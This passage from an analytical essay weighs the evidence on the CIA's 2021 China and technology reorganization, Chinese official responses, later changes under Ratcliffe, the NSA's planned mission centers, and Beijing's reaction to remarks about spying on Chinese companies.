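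Wilder wanted a separate institution for open-source information, but not for technology. On ChinaTalk, he argued for bringing back the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which had monitored and translated foreign media for decades. The same episode included a "serious request" for a version of ChatGPT that could analyze Chinese Communist Party documents as well as the scholar Alice Miller. Burns does not appear to have responded to either idea.

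In The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI?*, a senior adviser to Palantir, a data company that the CIA's venture capital arm had backed, welcomed the technology mission center and the CTO in 2023. The adviser said that leaders still had to turn such changes into "mission wins," and cited a 2021 task force that had found the intelligence agencies' culture "resistant to change." The adviser proposed that the agencies start by using AI to declassify old records. Palantir could expect to profit if the agencies bought more software, but the demand for results was fair. Giving the agency's view, Sheetal Patel, who led the technology mission center, told the podcast host Niki Christoff that working with companies had "never been so important" because the global competition in emerging technology was taking place in the private sector. Her explanation doesn't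 show what the center had achieved with its partners.

### Beijing's response

Myre thought the CIA had announced the China center publicly partly so that Beijing would notice. On October 8, a reporter asked Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, about the new unit. He called it "a typical symptom of the Cold War mentality," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2021* (2021). At the same press conference, Zhao praised talks that senior Chinese and American officials had held in Zurich two days earlier, and noted Washington's assurances that it did not seek a new Cold War. Kasonta, a London-based consultant, explicitly contrasted this diplomacy with the new center, though he conceded that Bloomberg had reported the plan for a China center in August.

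Some American critics told NPR that constant warnings about China could become a self-fulfilling prophecy and could distract the agency from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Cohen replied, "We are not the China Intelligence Agency." His reply answered the complaint about distraction but did not address the concern that the warnings could raise tensions.

China's ambassador in Washington, Qin Gang, ridiculed the reorganization, advising the United States to leave "007-style" plots to Hollywood, according to CGTN's *Ambassador Qin* (2021). In an opinion piece for the same state broadcaster, *Why is CIA's China Mission Center a '007-style' Cold War playbook?*, Han (2021) suggested that the CIA buy a printer and read China's published five-year plan. Such plans are useful, but they do not reveal what Xi Jinping intends to do about Taiwan.

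The Chinese military's newspaper took the matter more seriously than the diplomats did. Newsweek's *Chinese Military Newspaper Rails Against CIA, Calls for People's War* reports that the paper called for a "people's war" that would leave spies nowhere to hide, after state-controlled media circulated a video claiming that the CIA was recruiting speakers of Mandarin and other Chinese languages. This may matter more than the diplomats' remarks to the case officers Kolbe described, because suspicious neighbors can notice things that cameras miss.

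Chinese state media wrote about Burns again after his January 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Zhang's column in the state-run China Daily, *CIA chief shows US is truculently set in its ways* (2024), was about the essay and did not assess the reorganization. Zhang dismissed the CIA's practice of publishing selected secrets as disinformation, and mistook a doubling of the share of the CIA's budget devoted to China for a doubling of the share of the entire US budget. He mainly complained that the CIA reinforced Washington's anxieties when it should have been helping policymakers find a less adversarial course, though Burns would probably have said that choosing the course was the policymakers' job.

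## What the record shows on the disputed points

By late 2026, nearly five years had passed since the China center opened, long enough to check some of what its supporters and critics had expected. Most of the evidence comes from Burns, Ratcliffe and Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, who were describing their own work or their predecessors'.

### Money and staff

Like Zhang, the Washington Times (2024) misread the budget figure in Burns's *Foreign Affairs* essay, reporting that the CIA had "doubled its budget" to focus on China. Burns had written that the agency had more than doubled "the percentage of our overall budget focused on China" in two years.

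Burns's essay omits China's starting share of the CIA budget, so the growth in that share can't be converted into dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a budget of $10 billion. China's share would more than double if it rose from 2 to 5 percent or from 15 to 35 percent, but the first increase would add $300 million and the second $2 billion. The Washington Times cited outside estimates that the CIA spends more than $15 billion a year, but calculating the increase would also require the starting share.

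The share also depends on what the agency counts as China work. The CIA could classify spending on an officer in Africa who has followed Chinese port-building for years under Africa one year and China the next, even if the job stayed the same. Burns did not explain how the CIA classified such work. Some of the increase could be relabeling, though probably not all of it, since Burns also described new hiring and language training.

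The dates are consistent with the reorganization having led to more spending on China. Burns said both at Ditchley in July 2023 and in the essay six months later that the increase had taken place over about two years, so it began around the time he was planning or opening the China center. But spending on China was already growing. Carmack had pointed to a 20 percent rise across the intelligence agencies in their 2021 budget, and nobody outside the government can tell how much of the later growth would have happened without the new center.

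Burns's successors have been less specific. Ratcliffe gave no figure for China in his June 2026 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was still citing the doubling in September 2026, in *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China*.

The best-known staffing figure does not help in judging the reorganization. In April 2021, six months before the reorganization, Burns said that about a third of the agency's officers worked on technology, so the figure cannot be a result of it. He gave roughly the same figure in 2022, but "about a third" is too rough to show whether the share changed in the first year, since it could cover a rise from 31 to 35 percent.

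Ellis told the Billington cybersecurity conference on September 8, 2026 that the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals for the year and bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The anonymous former officer who wanted more people stealing secrets may welcome this, but Ellis was describing recruitment under Ratcliffe, and MeriTalk's article does not give the size of the class or the number of Mandarin speakers in it.

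The CIA can also shrink while recruiting many people. In an interview with Axios, *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Ellis called looming staff cuts "actually an opportunity in some ways" to reshape the workforce. At Billington he said he wanted a "minimal workforce" with more technical training than the CIA's staff had at the time. The agency was evidently still short of technical people five years after Burns made them a priority. Burns's goal of doubling the number of Mandarin speakers should be easier to check than most of his aims, but Ratcliffe did not report on its progress in his speech.

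### Intelligence on China

At Aspen in July 2023, Mary Louise Kelly asked Burns whether the CIA had rebuilt its network in China. "We've made progress," he replied, and said the agency was working very hard to have a strong human intelligence capability there, according to NTD's *Beijing Hits Back at CIA Chief’s Remark on Rebuilding Spy Network*. He did not say how much progress the agency had made or whether that progress began before the China center opened.

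Ratcliffe gave a much gloomier account to the House Intelligence Committee on March 26, 2025. He said collection against China had been "lacking in several areas" under the previous administration, mainly in human collection and in processing open-source information (The Washington Times (2025)). He had been in office for about two months and could see the secret evidence. He also had reasons to describe what he inherited as poor, since he worked for a president of the other party and was asking lawmakers to support a new approach. The newspaper noted that the failures began long before Burns, with China killing or imprisoning at least 18 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

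Both men could be right, because an agency that has lost most of its sources can recruit several good ones and still have far too few. Huminski's point about patience also applies. March 2025 was early to judge the center by its agents, since a junior official whom the CIA recruited in 2022 might not yet have had access to anything important.

The complaint about open-source information is harder to answer. Analysts can read Chinese company records without evading street cameras or spending years carefully handling sources, and Burns had particularly recommended AI for this work. If Ratcliffe was right, Wilder's case for a separate open-source service looks stronger than it did in 2023.

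China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, gives a third account, saying that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years, according to Global Times. The ministry has as much reason to claim a victory as the CIA has to claim a recovery, and its statement may also deter Chinese citizens from working for the United States.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their warning was about defending against Chinese spies, whereas Burns and Ratcliffe disagree about what the CIA learns about China. The House committee criticized the agencies' work on China in 2020, and a second review would be a better test than either director's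 claims.

The recent CIA successes that Ratcliffe listed in his June 2026 speech were in Venezuela and Iran. This proves little about China, since the agency would keep quiet about a well-placed agent in Beijing, whereas military raids become public anyway. But the Iran examples are relevant to another part of the 2021 reorganization, the closing of the Iran center. Ratcliffe said that the CIA had supplied a "flawless intelligence picture" for the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and had helped to find an American airman shot down in Iran the following spring. The CIA's list of centers from December 2024 did not include one for Iran. Unless Ratcliffe has quietly restored the center, the agency did this work without it. He was praising his own organization, and the agency might have done better still with a center, but the closure does not seem to have crippled the work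 on Iran.

### Adopting technology

Mulchandani had his technology strategy ready within nine months of starting as CTO. When Burns and Moore described their services' use of generative AI in 2024, they did not describe his role in it. A CTO who works through persuasion leaves little public record, and it is hard to separate his contribution from that of the directorates that run the agency's systems.

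Ratcliffe's June 2026 speech contains the most useful numbers on the subject, and they do not flatter the Burns years.

| | Before Ratcliffe took office | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to acquire enterprise technology | Average "as long as 24 months" | Goal of six months for most acquisitions |
| Security assessment afterward | At least nine more months | No figure given |
| Number of acquisitions | No figure given | Nearly 400 in six months |

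The two columns are hard to compare. The first row compares an old average with a new goal, and Ratcliffe said only that the agency was "moving towards" that goal. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* reported the goal as already met, stating that the time had fallen from nearly three years to roughly six months.

A count of acquisitions also doesn't measure how long each one took. An agency whose purchases each took 33 months could still complete 400 in half a year if it had started enough of them 33 months earlier. The 400 might include many small software licenses, which are much easier to buy than an agency-wide system. Ratcliffe said that 400 acquisitions would previously have taken several years, but he gave no earlier count.

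Ratcliffe attributed the improvement to a new acquisition framework, which introduced central vetting of suppliers and faster authorization of new computer systems. But the CIA (2026) announced the framework on February 9, less than five months before the speech, so some of the six months in which the agency made its 400 acquisitions must have come before the announcement. The CIA may already have been using parts of the framework by then. No purchase begun after the announcement was six months old by the time of the speech, so it was too early to know how many would miss the goal.

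If adoption did speed up in 2026, the 2021 measures might have helped, perhaps because Mulchandani's strategy made later adoption easier, or the whole improvement might be due to Ratcliffe. Rapid progress in commercial AI would also have pushed any director to buy faster. Isolating the effect of Burns's changes would require comparable acquisition times for 2021 and the end of his term, but Ratcliffe gave a single undated figure for the whole period before he arrived. The wait could have fallen from four years in 2021 to under three by 2025, or it could have stayed the same throughout.

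Still, if his figure is even roughly right for 2024, buying technology was very slow more than two years after Mulchandani started work. That suggests creating a CTO was not enough to fix the problem. It doesn't mean Mulchandani failed, since the duties the CIA published for him did not include running procurement.

Ratcliffe also admitted that the CIA had not always coordinated its approaches to individual companies very well, although building relationships with companies had been one of the technology mission center's jobs. He announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardize the agency's data and make it easier to find. AI tools depend on this work, and it was apparently still incomplete in 2026. Ratcliffe was speaking at an Amazon Web Services event to companies he hoped to work with, and had an interest in telling them that such problems were in the past.

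The CIA's technology purchases also don't show whether it uses the technology well. Ellis said in September that the agency was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses as it combined the models with real-world data. Like Burns before him, he described the effort but gave no measure of its results.

### What survived under Ratcliffe

The technology mission center, which Ratcliffe dissolved, lasted less than five years, as Pompeo's Korea and Iran centers had.

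The CIA listed the China Mission Center in December 2024, and Ratcliffe does not appear to have closed it. Closing it would be surprising, since he said in a June 2026 speech on the CIA's use of technology that China and emerging technologies were still the agency's top priorities. But he did not mention the center by name or refer to a CTO, and it is unclear whether the CTO post still exists and who, if anyone, holds it.

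Ratcliffe made three main structural changes of his own. He turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure and no longer has offensive cyber or open-source duties. He promoted the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA's cyber espionage arm, to a mission center, and described the directorate and the center as a shield and a sword. He also created an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies "a single point of access" to the agency.

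The published dates for these changes conflict. The Record dates the new directorate and the cyber center's promotion to 2025, while FedScoop dates the directorate to 2026. In the published text of his speech, Ratcliffe called the directorate's transformation recent but gave no year.

The partnerships office does part of the job that Burns gave to the technology mission center, so Ratcliffe seems to have accepted the need for that work but not Burns's way of organizing it. In the speech, Ratcliffe named AI, quantum computing and biotechnology as technologies that mattered to the CIA, but did not mention climate change or global health. This fits the view that the four subjects never belonged together, though the Trump administration's lack of interest in climate change would explain the omission just as well.

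Dissolving the technology center also removed one of the problems with the 2021 design, because the China center would now have one fewer rival for the lead in a case like the Chinese chip plant in Brazil. Someone in a different office would now have to assess how advanced the chips are.

Ratcliffe said the changes went beyond redrawing the organizational chart. Burns had described his own changes more modestly, as "smart adjustments". Both men used the flexibility of Brennan's system as Morell said Brennan intended, so a center's survival is a poor measure of its success. A director may close a useful center because he has different priorities, or keep a weak one because closing it would look soft on China.

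### The NSA's plan for China and AI centers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has since planned centers for much the same subjects. Citing anonymous sources, Matishak (2026) reported on September 13, in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, that the agency would replace its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. AI would have its own center rather than share one with climate and health.

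The NSA plan goes further than Burns's reorganization, which kept the CIA's directorates. If the NSA eliminates its own, the head of its China center will have one fewer set of bosses to persuade, but the agency will need another way to maintain professional standards across the five centers.

The NSA had also tried a smaller version. In *美情报机构重组*, a commentary on the plan, the Chinese researcher Guo (2026) noted that the agency set up a China Strategy Center in November 2022, at almost the same time that other American agencies were creating China units. Guo took the second attempt as a sign of Washington's obsession with China. It may also mean that the first unit had too little power, in which case any China center that can only coordinate could have the same problem.

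General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, gave the agency 30 days to begin a reorganization that includes new AI, China and cyber centers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also reported an expected start in October, and Matishak's sources expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027. Whether the NSA kept to the October date is unconfirmed. The agency's last big reorganization, about a decade ago, is a reason for caution, since Matishak found that current and former officials still regard it as a failure that added to the confusion. The NSA's plan shows that intelligence chiefs like the idea of China and AI centers, but that is weaker evidence for the CIA's versions than a finding that they worked.

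### Ellis on Chinese companies

Burns had wanted the technology mission center to study foreign civilian technology, and demand for that intelligence continued after the center closed. According to MeriTalk, Ellis said at Billington that competition with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector rather than in government or military systems. AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director*, a report on the same appearance, quotes him as saying that success would mean giving policymakers "a decisive intelligence advantage" in the economic competition.

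Neither report quotes Ellis as naming Chinese companies as targets. According to Global Times, he considered information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies to be intelligence for the CIA, and The New York Times called his comments "rare". CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported more cautiously that he had "implied" that American agencies were spying on Beijing. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 11, describing the remarks as "brazen claims that Chinese enterprises are legitimate targets for espionage", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

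China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of ignoring its own rules, citing a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order. Both forbid American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but neither bans all spying on foreign companies. The CIA could therefore spy on a Chinese chipmaker to tell the president whether Beijing might cut off supplies, but it could not steal the chipmaker's designs for an American competitor.

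Ellis's reported remarks at Billington do not cross that line. His interview with Axios the year before would have given the ministry a stronger argument. Axios described the CIA's top priority as China and, in particular, helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage". Only the quoted words are his, and the help might consist of warnings about Chinese spies. Still, an official would need more careful wording to reassure foreign companies that the CIA will not steal for their competitors.

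His openness may also have a practical drawback, because it warns engineers at Chinese AI companies and their employers' security departments that American spies may be interested in the engineers' work. Global Times joked that the CIA was turning into the "China Intelligence Agency", a label Cohen had rejected in 2021, and the Commerce Ministry threatened to punish offenders under China's Counter-Espionage Law.
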